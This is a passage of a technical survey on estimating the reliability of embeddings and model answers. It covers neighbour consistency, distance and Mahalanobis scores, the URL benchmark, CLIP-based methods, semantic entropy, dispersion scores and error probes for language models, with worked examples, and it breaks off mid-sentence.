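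NC may not distinguish between most inputs when it is computed across very different models. If 1% of neighbours match on average, most inputs share none of their ten neighbours and get a score of zero. A smaller reference set or a much larger $k$ would separate these inputs better, but would measure a coarser kind of agreement. Image and caption models are an extreme case because a caption leaves out most of what is in the picture. Two image models would probably agree more.

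Researchers have not settled on a test of convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) finds that four studies used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. It also cites a result that links neighbour measures to comparisons of which of two inputs is nearer to a third, the anchor. If no two distances from an anchor are equal, two models agree on every such comparison exactly when their neighbour lists match for every $k$. NC at $k=100$ tests only part of this agreement, because it compares only which inputs are among the nearest 100.

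### What convergence would do to an uncertainty score

Convergence would make agreement between models easier to measure, because fewer of the differences between their embeddings would be ones that only stretched the embedding space or reordered neighbours harmlessly. Low NC would then be more likely to indicate a real difference in how the models treat an input. This would make ensembles of existing models, like the three that Ma and colleagues compared, easier to interpret.

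Agreement between models would not necessarily become more informative if the models became more alike. Suppose two models sort photographs into two groups, and each misclassifies 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of photographs and exactly one is wrong on 18%. Disagreement then reveals 90% of each model's errors, and only about 1.2% of the photographs on which they agree are misclassified. Now suppose the models have become more alike, so that both are wrong on 8% of photographs and each alone is wrong on another 2%. They agree on 96% of photographs instead of 82%, but disagreement reveals only 20% of each model's errors, and about 8.3% of the photographs on which they agree are misclassified.

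| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Photographs on which the models agree | 82% | 96% |
| Share of these that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Share of each model's errors that disagreement exposes | 90% | 20% |

The effect of convergence on uncertainty estimates thus depends on what the models converge to. Losing disagreement does little harm if the models approach an accurate picture of the world, because errors also become rarer. But models that become alike because they learn from similar data may keep the same mistakes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but questions whether the models and their capacity can fully explain it, because an embedding also depends on the data. *CANDOR* found overlap between different medical models' discordant images, which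 fits that view.

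## Benchmarks of uncertainty scores that need only one model

NC and PNC compare neighbour lists across several versions of a network. Other methods give each input an uncertainty score from a single network, so they avoid the problem of unrelated coordinates. Some compute the score directly from the embeddings of a trained model, while others need a network with an extra output trained to estimate uncertainty.

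### Distance, density and length

The simplest score is the distance from an input's embedding to its nearest neighbours in a reference set. Park and colleagues trace it to research on novelty detection, the task of finding inputs unlike the training data. The score can be the distance to the closest reference input or the average distance to the closest $k$, which is less sensitive to a single odd reference input.

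A close neighbour suggests that the training data contained similar inputs, and a smooth head will treat the two alike. Distance is also a rough measure of density, meaning how thickly the reference inputs fill that part of the space. If the $k$th nearest of $n$ reference inputs is at distance $r$ in a space with $d$ coordinates, a standard estimate of the density is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r^d}$$

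where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one. Doubling $r$ divides the density by 4 when there are two coordinates and by about $10^{154}$ when there are 512. The values are hard to interpret in such a large space, but ranking inputs by this density is the same as ranking them by distance to the $k$th neighbour.

*Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning* (Ardeshir and Azizan, 2022) was an early attempt to predict an input's downstream performance from its embedding alone. Ardeshir and Azizan noted that the usual uncertainty methods are hard to adapt to contrastive models, which train on pairs of inputs and have no correct output for a single one. Another account of this work, *Embedding Reliability*, describes two measures, which are the density of the training data around the embedding and the consistency of the representations in that neighbourhood. Both often correlated strongly with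 downstream accuracy. Ardeshir and Azizan later worked with Park on NC.

Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, although a class may spread widely in one direction and barely at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance to the centre of class $c$ allows for this:

$$D_c(x)=\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of the class, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how far embeddings spread around their class centres in each direction. The uncertainty score is the distance to the closest class. Suppose the embeddings of fox photographs have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. An embedding 0.5 from the fox centre then has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 if it lies along the first axis and 5 if it lies along the second.

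An invertible linear map changes the embeddings, the centres and $\Sigma$ together, and these changes cancel in the Mahalanobis distance. The distance is therefore unaffected by any change that a linear head can undo, including the stretches that can disturb NC's neighbour lists. But it requires class labels for the reference inputs, and enough of those inputs to estimate $\Sigma$, which has 131,328 distinct entries for 512-dimensional embeddings. Without labels, one can fit a single centre to the whole reference set, but the score then measures only how unusual an input is overall.

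The norm, or length, of an embedding needs no reference set. *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark discussed below, reports that image networks tend to place inputs with few familiar features close to the origin. In a network trained much like SimCLR, images from unfamiliar datasets had shorter embeddings on average than familiar images. The norm separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that a random unfamiliar image had a shorter embedding than a random familiar one 73% of the time. The training loss did not directly reward this difference in length, because it used only the directions of the embeddings.

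An embedding with a small norm also makes a linear head less confident. For example, a logistic head with weights (1, 0) and no bias term gives the embedding (3, 0) a probability of 0.95 and (0.3, 0) a probability of 0.57. Part of the correlation between the norm and the entropy of a head's predictions therefore comes from the head's arithmetic and isn't evidence of accuracy.

The norm also depends on the origin. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes which inputs have large norms, even though a head can cancel the shift. If a provider rescales all embeddings to length one, the norm is always 1, so it cannot rank inputs.

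Distance and norm can contradict each other, because length enters into Euclidean distance. If two vectors have lengths $a$ and $b$ and the cosine between them is $c$, their squared distance is $a^2+b^2-2abc$. Consider two photographs:

| | Length of its embedding | Length of nearest reference embedding | Cosine between them | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharp photograph | 10 | 5 | 0.95 | 5.5 |
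| murky photograph | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The sharp photograph scores better on the norm and the cosine, because its vector is longer and points in almost the same direction as its neighbour's. The murky photograph scores better on Euclidean distance, because short vectors are all near the origin and therefore near one another. This fits the seed experiments, where nearest distance did much worse with Euclidean than with cosine distance. Even with cosine distance, nearest distance trailed NC and PNC on average, as did the norm.

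### Unfamiliar inputs and unreliable embeddings

These scores come largely from out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input resembles the training data. Representation reliability is about whether heads will make good predictions from the input's embedding. Heads can predict poorly from the embedding of an input that resembles the training data, and well from the embedding of one that doesn't.

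Suppose a network trained only on photographs embeds a clean pencil drawing of a fox. The drawing's embedding may be further from those of all the reference photographs than almost any real photograph's embedding is. If it still lies on the fox side of every task's boundary, all the heads classify the drawing correctly, so its embedding is reliable even though the drawing is out-of-distribution.

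Now suppose the training data contain many blurred animals photographed at dusk, and a new photograph shows a fox in the same conditions. Its embedding lies among those of the other blurred animals, very close to the nearest one, but heads cannot use it to distinguish a fox from a dog. The photograph is in-distribution, but its embedding is unreliable. Nearest distance would rank these two inputs in the wrong order.

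A network often represents unfamiliar inputs poorly, because it has had less opportunity to learn how to represent them. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can therefore help find poorly represented ones when the inputs vary a lot in familiarity. It helps less when every input comes from the same new dataset.

### Embeddings that are probability distributions

A network can also be designed to produce its own uncertainty estimate. *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) trained networks that turn each image into a probability distribution over embeddings instead of a single point. The simplest distribution is a Gaussian with a centre and a variance for each coordinate. A mixture of two Gaussians can cover two separate regions, such as the fox cluster and the dog cluster.

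Training uses pairs of images with a label for whether they match, meaning that they belong to the same class. For two points $z_1$ and $z_2$, the estimated probability of a match is

$$p(\text{match}\mid z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(a\|z_1-z_2\|-b\big)}$$

where training also sets the constants $a>0$ and $b$. For two images, the method draws eight points from each distribution and averages this probability over the 64 pairs. The loss penalises wrong match predictions. It also includes a small penalty, a KL divergence, for distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. This makes precision costly, so the network has a reason to produce a narrow distribution only where that improves its match predictions.

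The penalty mattered in one of the two settings where Oh and colleagues removed it. For images of three handwritten digits, with nothing hidden, the correlation between the uncertainty score and accuracy fell from 0.69 to −0.08 without the penalty. For images of two digits, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.75.

The uncertainty score is the self-mismatch probability, the chance that an image fails to match itself:

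$$\eta(x)=1-p(\text{match}\mid x,x)$$

Suppose $a=2$ and $b=3$. For a clear photograph of a fox, every sample falls at nearly the same point, so the distance between two samples is about 0. The match probability is 0.95 and $\eta$ is 0.05. For a blurred photograph, half the samples fall in the fox cluster and half in the dog cluster, 4 units away. Two samples are equally likely to land in the same cluster, where their match probability is 0.95, or in different clusters, where it is 0.007. The average is 0.48, so $\eta$ is 0.52.

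Self-mismatch has a meaningful scale, unlike a raw variance. If all embeddings were ten times larger, $a$ could shrink to a tenth and $\eta$ would stay the same.

Oh and colleagues tested the method on images of two or three handwritten digits side by side, some with a black rectangle over part of a digit. They used embeddings with only two or three dimensions, because every method was almost perfect with more. With two digits and two dimensions, a nearest-neighbour classifier recognised 58% of the obscured images from ordinary embeddings and 76% from Gaussian ones.

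The uncertainty score was tested by sorting the images into 20 bins by $\eta$ and computing Kendall's tau between a bin's uncertainty and its accuracy, with the sign set so that positive is good. For the single-Gaussian version, tau was 0.71 to 0.76 on clean images and 0.47 to 0.67 on obscured ones. Averaging over a bin removes most of the variation between individual images, so these figures can't be compared with those for NC, which look much worse. On the same digits, distance to the nearest neighbour did poorly as an uncertainty score.

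Such a variance mostly reflects ambiguity in the input, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The training data include obscured digits that could belong to either of two classes, so the network can learn to spread its distribution for them. It gets no comparable training signal for classes that are missing from the data. In preliminary tests by Oh and colleagues, $\eta$ detected obscured digits well, but it was less effective at detecting digit combinations that were not in the training set.

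Later methods of this kind don't always need labels. MCInfoNCE, for example, trains on altered copies of the same photograph, as SimCLR does, but samples from a distribution around each embedding. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) also uses a distribution, but for uncertainty about the hidden parts of an image, whose embeddings its network predicts from the visible parts. This uncertainty doesn't measure whether the embedding of the visible image is reliable.

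### The URL benchmark

The URL benchmark (for "uncertainty-aware representation learning") compares such methods on datasets that they were not trained on. It takes four steps:

1. Embed every image in a new labelled dataset and give each one an uncertainty score.
2. Find each image's nearest neighbour in the same dataset.
3. Count the embedding as correct if the neighbour has the same class, and as wrong otherwise.
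4. Compute the probability that a random wrong embedding has a higher uncertainty than a random correct one.

The result is called the R-AUROC. As with any AUROC, guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. For example, suppose two wrong embeddings have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones have 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong embedding has the higher uncertainty in three of the four wrong–correct pairs, so the R-AUROC is 0.75.

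An embedding that is wrong in this sense can still support correct downstream predictions. A fox whose nearest neighbour is a dog fails the test for species, but a head that separates animals from vehicles can still classify it correctly. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that every downstream prediction from such an embedding will be wrong. R-AUROC measures uncertainty about one set of classes with a nearest-neighbour classifier, whereas representation reliability averages over many tasks.

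The benchmark covers eleven methods, each trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a ResNet-50 and with a vision transformer:

- two baselines: the entropy of an ordinary classifier's predictions, and the norm of a contrastive network's embeddings
- five methods that use probability distributions over embeddings, including hedged instance embeddings and MCInfoNCE
- loss prediction, in which a small extra network estimates the classifier's loss on each image, and a classifier based on Gaussian processes
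- dropout, and an "ensemble" of ten classifier heads on one shared network

The test images showed birds, cars and products for sale online. MCInfoNCE had the best average R-AUROC at 0.569, followed by loss prediction at 0.568. A ResNet-50 trained with labels from the test classes reached 0.68, so the best methods covered a little over a third of the gap between guessing and ordinary supervised training. But the embeddings themselves transferred well. The best ResNet-50 found a neighbour of the right class for 48% of images, compared with 54% after training on the test classes.

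Two other distribution-based methods also did fairly well, and methods that estimate variance or loss directly had an advantage on the transformer. The two baselines and the ensembles did badly. The ensemble results aren't evidence against NC, because the ten heads shared one embedding and differed only in their ImageNet class predictions.

A model's R-AUROC on ImageNet barely predicted its R-AUROC on new datasets. Most models scored above 0.7 on ImageNet, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.09. A simple test based on cropping was a better predictor. Cropping an image removes information, so the model's uncertainty about it should rise. The share of ImageNet images for which it did rise had a rank correlation of 0.54 with R-AUROC on the new datasets.

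Kirchhof and colleagues chose the settings for each method using labelled validation images from the new datasets. A user without labels couldn't do that and would probably get lower scores. Choosing the settings with the best R-AUROC can also harm the embeddings. For hedged instance embeddings on the transformer, these settings raised R-AUROC by 0.01 but cut the share of correct neighbours by 21 percentage points, compared with the settings that gave the best embeddings.

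R-AUROC seems to be a valid measure of the quality of a model's uncertainties. On five other datasets, where several people had labelled each image, models with a higher R-AUROC also had uncertainties that more closely matched how much the annotators disagreed (rank correlation 0.80).

Kirchhof and colleagues also tested how well the same scores distinguish ImageNet from new datasets, and the methods ranked differently. Classifier entropy and the norm, which had failed on URL, were among the best at detecting unfamiliar data, while loss prediction and most distribution-based methods did worse. This is good evidence that detecting unfamiliar data differs in practice from the problem URL tests.

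Mixing familiar and unfamiliar images can hide the difference between predicting which embeddings are wrong and detecting unfamiliar images. Suppose half the images are familiar, with 20% of their embeddings wrong, and half are unfamiliar, with 50% wrong. A score that only identifies which half an image is from has an R-AUROC of 0.5 within each half but 0.66 on the mixture, because 71% of the wrong embeddings are unfamiliar and only 38% of the correct ones are. In the benchmark's test on mixtures, the ranking of most methods followed their ranking for detecting unfamiliar data.

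### Pretrained uncertainties on more data

*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) improved the loss-prediction method. In the original version, the uncertainty output and the classifier trained the same network and interfered with each other. The new version freezes the network and trains only a small uncertainty head on its embeddings. Storing the embeddings in advance made training up to 180 times faster. Training the head for a large vision transformer took under two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

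The new head also predicts only the order of the losses. For two images where $x_1$ has the higher classification loss, its penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\ m-(u(x_1)-u(x_2))\big)$$

with $m=0.1$. If the uncertainties $u$ are 0.30 and 0.25, the penalty is 0.05, and it disappears once $x_1$ leads by at least 0.1. (The printed formula has the sign reversed, but the accompanying description makes the intention clear.) Only the ranking matters, so the values aren't probabilities of error.

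On URL's three datasets, the average R-AUROC rose to 0.608. Freezing the network accounted for about 0.02 of the improvement over a reimplementation of the original, which was within the variation between runs. Training on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with about 21,000 classes, added about 0.03. The results varied widely over twelve unseen datasets:

| Dataset | Pretrained uncertainty | Entropy of the ImageNet-21k classifier |
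|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| Birds | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Online products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| Cars | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| House numbers | 0.495 | 0.524 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.652 | 0.648 |

The entropy of a plain classifier did almost as well as the uncertainty head. It averaged 0.584 on birds, cars and products, above the best method in the original benchmark, URL, where classifier entropy had failed with 1,000 classes. The networks also differ, but much of the progress since URL seems to come from a larger labelled dataset that covers more of the test classes. Kirchhof and colleagues dismiss the classifier as impractical because its output layer alone has 17 million weights, but someone who already has that layer may not need the uncertainty head.

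Their other experiments suggest that the head measures ambiguity in the image. Blurring, covering, zooming in on or adding noise to an image raised its uncertainty. The head also tended to give higher uncertainty to ImageNet photographs that people found ambiguous (AUROC 0.70). But it was no better than guessing at separating unseen datasets from the training data (AUROC 0.503). Kirchhof and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a user with a new dataset wants to distinguish between images that are all unfamiliar. However, the score also can't be used to detect when a whole dataset is beyond the network's abilities, as with the house numbers.

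As a practical test, they also searched the Oxford Pets photographs for an animal of the same breed as the one in a query photograph. The nearest photograph showed the wrong breed 22.8% of the time. Rejecting the most uncertain 10% of queries lowered this to 19.6%, which is over a third of the possible improvement, since the rate would have fallen to 14.2% if every rejected query had been an error. Also removing the most uncertain 10% of photographs from the collection lowered the rate to 16.3%.

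*On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (2025) extends the idea to satellite and aerial images. It evaluates pretrained uncertainties both within the representation space and against the uncertainties of task-specific models. The second comparison helps detect scores that predict only nearest-neighbour errors.

### Vision-language models

CLIP and SigLIP classify an image by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and predicting the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity. The similarity can be high even when the predicted class is wrong.

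Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, check the chosen class against labelled images. Their method works as follows:

1. Embed labelled images of each class and reduce the embeddings to 128 coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
2. Fit a Gaussian to each class.
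3. Let the model classify a new image from the captions as usual, and call the probability of the chosen class $p_{\max}$.
4. Compute the image's log-density under every class's Gaussian, convert these values to shares that add up to one, and call the chosen class's share $s_d$.
5. Set the uncertainty to $1-(p_{\max}+s_d)/2$.

Suppose the model classifies a fox as a dog with $p_{\max}=0.9$, but the embedding is unusual for a dog, so $s_d=0.1$. The uncertainty is then 0.5. For a typical dog with both values at 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1.

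Step 4 is closely related to Mahalanobis distance, because the log-density of a Gaussian is

$$-\tfrac12 D_c(x)^2-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c+\text{constant}$$

with a separate covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each class. Reducing the number of coordinates first is essential, according to Lin and colleagues, probably because CLIP's embeddings barely vary in some directions and dividing by a tiny variance makes the distance unstable. The method works with as few as ten images per class. Ten images cannot determine a full covariance matrix for 128 coordinates, but the method also has a version that estimates only one variance per coordinate.

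Lin and colleagues tested error detection on five datasets: general objects, flowers, food, satellite images and textures. They report that their method's AUROC was 4% to 23% higher than that of the next best method, and that its false positive rate was 11% to 31% lower at a threshold that keeps 95% of true positives. Methods that represent images and captions as probability distributions often did worse than $p_{\max}$. One of them was BayesVLM, which applies a Laplace approximation to CLIP. Lin and colleagues point out that these methods had other aims, such as calibration or higher accuracy.

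The comparison also favours their method because it uses labelled images of the test classes, which most of the other methods don't. Its main competitor, TrustVLM, uses such images too but represents each class by a single average embedding. The advantage over TrustVLM is therefore better evidence that modelling the spread of a class helps. The method estimates uncertainty for one classification task, not for the embedding in general.

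Gomez (2025), in *Over the Top-1*, studies retrieval with CLIP, in which an image is the query and captions are the candidates, or the reverse. He proposes three scores that need no training:

- the cosine similarity between the query and its best match
- how consistently the same item comes first across dropout samples or the members of an ensemble
- the smallest deliberate change to the query that puts a different item first

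The smallest change can distinguish queries that have the same best similarity. Suppose, for simplicity, that the change applies directly to the query's embedding and that the top two candidates both have length one and are a distance of 1 apart. If their similarities to the query are 0.30 and 0.29, a change of length 0.01 makes them equal, whereas similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 require a change of length 0.1.

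Gomez reports that his consistency score is better calibrated on two standard retrieval benchmarks than probabilistic methods that require training. The score is close to PNC with $k=1$, but it uses dropout instead of added noise and the retrieval candidates as the reference set. The result suggests that agreement between neighbours across altered copies is also useful for large vision-language models, although retrieval tests only whether the top match is right.

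### Requirements, and the missing comparison with NC

The methods differ most in the labels and training they require.

| Score | Labels | Training after the embedding model is finished |
|---|---|---|
| nearest distance, norm | none | none |
| Mahalanobis distance to classes | classes of the reference inputs | none |
| hedged instance embeddings | matching and non-matching pairs | the whole network |
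| MCInfoNCE | none | the whole network |
| pretrained visual uncertainties | classes of the pretraining images | a small head |
| class-wise Gaussians for CLIP | about ten images or more per class | none |
| dropout consistency in CLIP retrieval | none | none |

Only nearest distance and the norm seem to have been compared directly with NC and PNC. Park and colleagues write that their experiments also cover the measures of Ardeshir and Azizan, but they don't list those measures among their baselines. URL doesn't include NC or PNC, and Park and colleagues didn't test any of the methods that did well on URL. The norm is the only score included in both. It was a serious competitor to NC on new datasets but did badly on URL.

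The published numbers can't fill this gap because they are computed over different pairs. An R-AUROC of 0.608 means that about 61% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.12 means that about 56% are. But R-AUROC counts only pairs with one correct and one wrong embedding, whereas tau counts every pair, including those with almost the same reliability, which are harder to order.

A direct comparison would be easy to run, because URL accepts any number as an uncertainty score. PNC could be computed from the weights of the networks in the benchmark. But the test might favour PNC, since URL defines errors by nearest neighbours and PNC also depends on them. Scoring the same images with linear heads as well would show whether any advantage carries over to ordinary downstream tasks.

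## Tests on language models and text embeddings

Comparing outputs avoids the problem of unrelated coordinates only if the outputs have a fixed meaning, as a classifier's do. A language model answers in free text, so it can word the same answer in many ways. If someone asks it for the capital of France several times, it may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which all mean the same thing.

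### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, measure entropy over meanings instead of wordings. They call the result semantic entropy and compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from one language model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model, trained to recognise implication, makes this decision.
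3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

In their example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", no two answers would share a meaning, so the entropy would stay at 0.94.

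A user sees only the sampled answers and has to estimate the entropy from them. The printed estimator averages the negative log-probability over the groups, counting each group once. For Paris and London this gives 1.20, although the entropy of two meanings can't exceed 0.69. The estimator would be unbiased, as Kuhn and colleagues say it is, only if it averaged over the samples, so that a common meaning counted more often than a rare one.

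The method also depends on how accurate the implication model is. Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 generated answers they labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Wrongly separating even one of ten equally likely answers from the other nine raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33.

On trivia questions, with a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy predicted which answers were correct better than either ordinary entropy or asking the model whether its answer was true. But all the samples come from one model, so if it always answers "London", its semantic entropy is zero even if that is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues expect that an ensemble would improve the estimates, but consider training several large models too expensive.

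### Measuring spread with one encoder

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, object that an answer may fit several groups equally well. Their Radial Dispersion Score (RDS) needs no groups. It embeds all $N$ sampled answers with one text embedding model, the encoder, and rescales the vectors to length one. It then adds up their distances from the mean vector $\bar u$:

$$\text{RDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|u_i-\bar u\|_1$$

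Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Suppose the encoder places "Paris" at (1, 0) and "London" at (0.6, 0.8). Ten answers of "Paris" have an RDS of 0. Nine answers of "Paris" and one of "London" have a mean embedding of (0.96, 0.08) and an RDS of 2.16. Five of each have an RDS of 6.

The subtraction is meaningful because the same encoder embeds every answer, so the embeddings share a coordinate system, which separately trained embedding models lack. The answers could come from different language models, although Nguyen and colleagues sample them from one model at a time.

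They also tested the average squared Euclidean distance from the mean, which they called EigenEmbed. It uses the formula for feature variance, but applies it to ten answers in one space instead of one input in ten spaces. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating wrong answers from correct ones, averaged over four language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPQA and SciQ contain science questions, and the other two sets contain arithmetic.

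| Score | GPQA | SciQ | Arithmetics | SVAMP | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS, weighted by the answers' probabilities | 0.660 | 0.759 | 0.876 | 0.895 | 0.797 |
| RDS | 0.648 | 0.756 | 0.868 | 0.884 | 0.789 |
| feature variance in the encoder's space | 0.637 | 0.744 | 0.844 | 0.879 | 0.776 |
| share of answers outside the majority | 0.537 | 0.732 | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.756 |
| semantic entropy | 0.506 | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.697 |

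Feature variance comes close to RDS here, although it mostly did poorly across separately trained image networks. One of the two versions of RDS came first in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but Nguyen and colleagues write that their scores beat the alternatives in every setting. Semantic entropy was no better than guessing on GPQA, the hardest question set.

The labels for the science questions are fairly crude. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so a correct answer in unusual words could count as wrong. The arithmetic results are more trustworthy in this respect because they required an exact match.

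Unlike feature variance in one space, RDS has the weakness of depending on the encoder's axes, because it sums absolute coordinates. If half of ten answers lie at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), RDS is 10. Turning the encoder's space by 45 degrees raises it to 14.1, although the answers are as far apart as before. Nguyen and colleagues consider it an advantage that RDS can still vary when the mean vector is zero, where feature variance is always at its maximum of 1. In that case, however, each answer's contribution depends only on how its vector lies relative to the axes. A version of RDS with Euclidean distance doesn't depend on the axes and averaged 0.782, so the choice of distance has little effect on performance.

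### When the encoder misplaces an answer

A shared encoder makes the answers comparable, but its embeddings also have to reflect what the answers mean. If the encoder barely distinguishes numbers and places "x = 1" and "x = 10" at nearly the same point, the spread will be small even if the language model gives them similar probabilities. An encoder that is sensitive to style could make the spread too large by placing a short answer far from a longer one with the same meaning.

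Nguyen and colleagues tried two larger encoders on answers from one language model. On GPQA, the AUROC of the encoder-based scores fell by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. On the arithmetic word problems in SVAMP, the AUROC of the weighted version of RDS changed by at most 0.2 points. The choice of encoder may matter more for specialised text, but one language model and two question sets are weak evidence. Comparing each answer's neighbours across several encoders could identify answers that the encoders place inconsistently, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't try this.

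The number of sampled answers also matters. For the same language model on GPQA, RDS had an AUROC of 0.602 with five answers and 0.675 with ten. With five answers, another score based on the similarities between pairs of answers did better, at 0.638.

RDS can also rate individual answers by their distance from the mean. Choosing the answer nearest the weighted mean gave an average accuracy of 63.2%, compared with 61.5% for majority voting. This method can't help when most of the samples share a mistake.

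### The spread of hidden states

A language model's own hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer, can replace an external encoder. The vectors for all the sampled answers are then in that model's coordinate system. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers often don't give.

*INSIDE*, a 2024 paper, introduced a score of this kind called EigenScore. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as the sum of the variances of the hidden states' coordinates over the sampled answers. They present it as a stand-in for the entropy of a Gaussian distribution, but the two can differ because the entropy depends on the determinant of the covariance matrix. For uncorrelated coordinates, the determinant is the product of their variances. Two coordinates with variances of 1 and 1 have the same sum as two with 1.9 and 0.1, but the entropy is 0.83 lower in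 the second case.

EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.636 on the three language models for which Nguyen and colleagues computed it. The same variance formula reached 0.782 on those models when they applied it to the external encoder's embeddings. Sharing a coordinate system is therefore not enough to make the spread of representations a good measure of uncertainty. Hidden states may vary with wording and length as well as meaning, while the encoder is trained to place similar sentences together. EigenScore's AUROC also varied widely between models. On the Arithmetics questions, it was 0.857 for Falcon3 but only 0.584 for the smaller of two Llama models.

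### Probes trained to recognise errors

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal signals whether its answer is correct. Unlike the spread of hidden states, a probe needs labelled examples, but it can learn which directions in the representation space matter and ignore the rest. It also needs only one answer to each question.

Studies of probes often change the input signals, the training data and the type of probe at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these separately. They tested 19 kinds of input on five language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

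When training and test questions came from the same dataset, a linear probe on the raw hidden states was hard to outperform. Simple summaries of the model's attention, which measure how much it draws on the question and on its own earlier words, did about as well. More complex probes helped with weak inputs but added little with strong ones. With the strongest inputs, probes needed only 128 to 256 labelled answers for training to reach most of their performance.

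The way in which the researchers obtained the answers and their labels also had a large effect:

- Asking the model for a one-sentence explanation generally made its errors harder to detect than asking for a direct answer. Longer reasoning recovered some of the loss and occasionally did as well or better.
- Probes learned best from labels that another language model assigned by judging whether an answer was right. Labels based on overlapping words were worse. The same judge supplies the study's default labels, so part of its advantage may come from matching the test labels.

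Probes performed clearly worse on a new dataset, especially one with a different question format. The advantage of using raw hidden states shrank, while probes given more compressed inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, kept more of their performance. Complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. Srey and colleagues suggest that raw hidden states may carry task-specific biases, which a probe can learn instead of a general sign of error. A probe's accuracy on the dataset it was trained on is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on others.

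They also applied probes trained on these short questions to claims within longer texts on 500 people, places, works and events. Some remained competitive with probes trained on a limited number of labels from the new setting and with methods that sample many answers, though the results varied between settings. An existing probe is therefore a reasonable starting point when the new task has no labels yet.

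A linear probe trained on one model's hidden states cannot be transferred to a separately trained model without first aligning the two spaces, because their coordinates are unrelated. A probe on output probabilities needs no such alignment, because probabilities are on the same scale in both models, though a probability of 0.9 may be less trustworthy in one of them.

### Combining text embedding models

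The coordinates of different text embedding models are again unrelated. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* combines several such models and gives more weight to those with lower estimated uncertainty.

The method fits a Laplace approximation to each model's last layer, using a few thousand labelled pairs of texts for the main tests. This turns the embedding of a text $x$ by model $k$ into a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k(x)$, the original embedding, and covariance $\Sigma_k(x)$. The weight of model $k$ is

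$$w_k(x)=\frac{\exp\big(-\text{tr}\,\Sigma_k(x)/T\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(-\text{tr}\,\Sigma_j(x)/T\big)}$$

where $\text{tr}\,\Sigma_k$ is the sum of the coordinates' variances and $T$ controls how strongly the weights respond to it. With $T=1.8$, the value in the main tests, two models with total variances of 0.2 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The combined embedding is the weighted sum of the models' vectors. To compare two texts, the method divides the similarity of their combined embeddings by a term that grows with its variance $\sigma_s^2$:

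$$\hat s=\frac{\mu_s}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_s^2/8}}$$

A similarity of 0.8 with a variance of 0.5 falls to 0.73.

The weighted sum adds the models' embeddings coordinate by coordinate without first aligning them. The embeddings must have equal length, but nothing guarantees that their coordinates correspond. The paper justifies the sum by citing the models' shared architecture, their overlapping training data, and canonical correlations of 98.3% to 99.9% between their embeddings.

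The correlations don't support the defence because canonical correlation analysis ignores rotations and every other invertible linear map, so it can't show that the coordinates correspond. The 98.3% correlation is between a Chinese model and an Arabic one. On Arabic questions, the Chinese model scored 0.6 out of 100 for the quality of its top ten search results and the Arabic model scored 71.5, so two models can correlate almost perfectly and still perform very differently. Using too few texts could also have inflated the correlation.

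Adding unaligned vectors can still work for search. Suppose two models embed a query as $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a passage as $c_1$ and $c_2$. With equal weights, the similarity of the sums is proportional to

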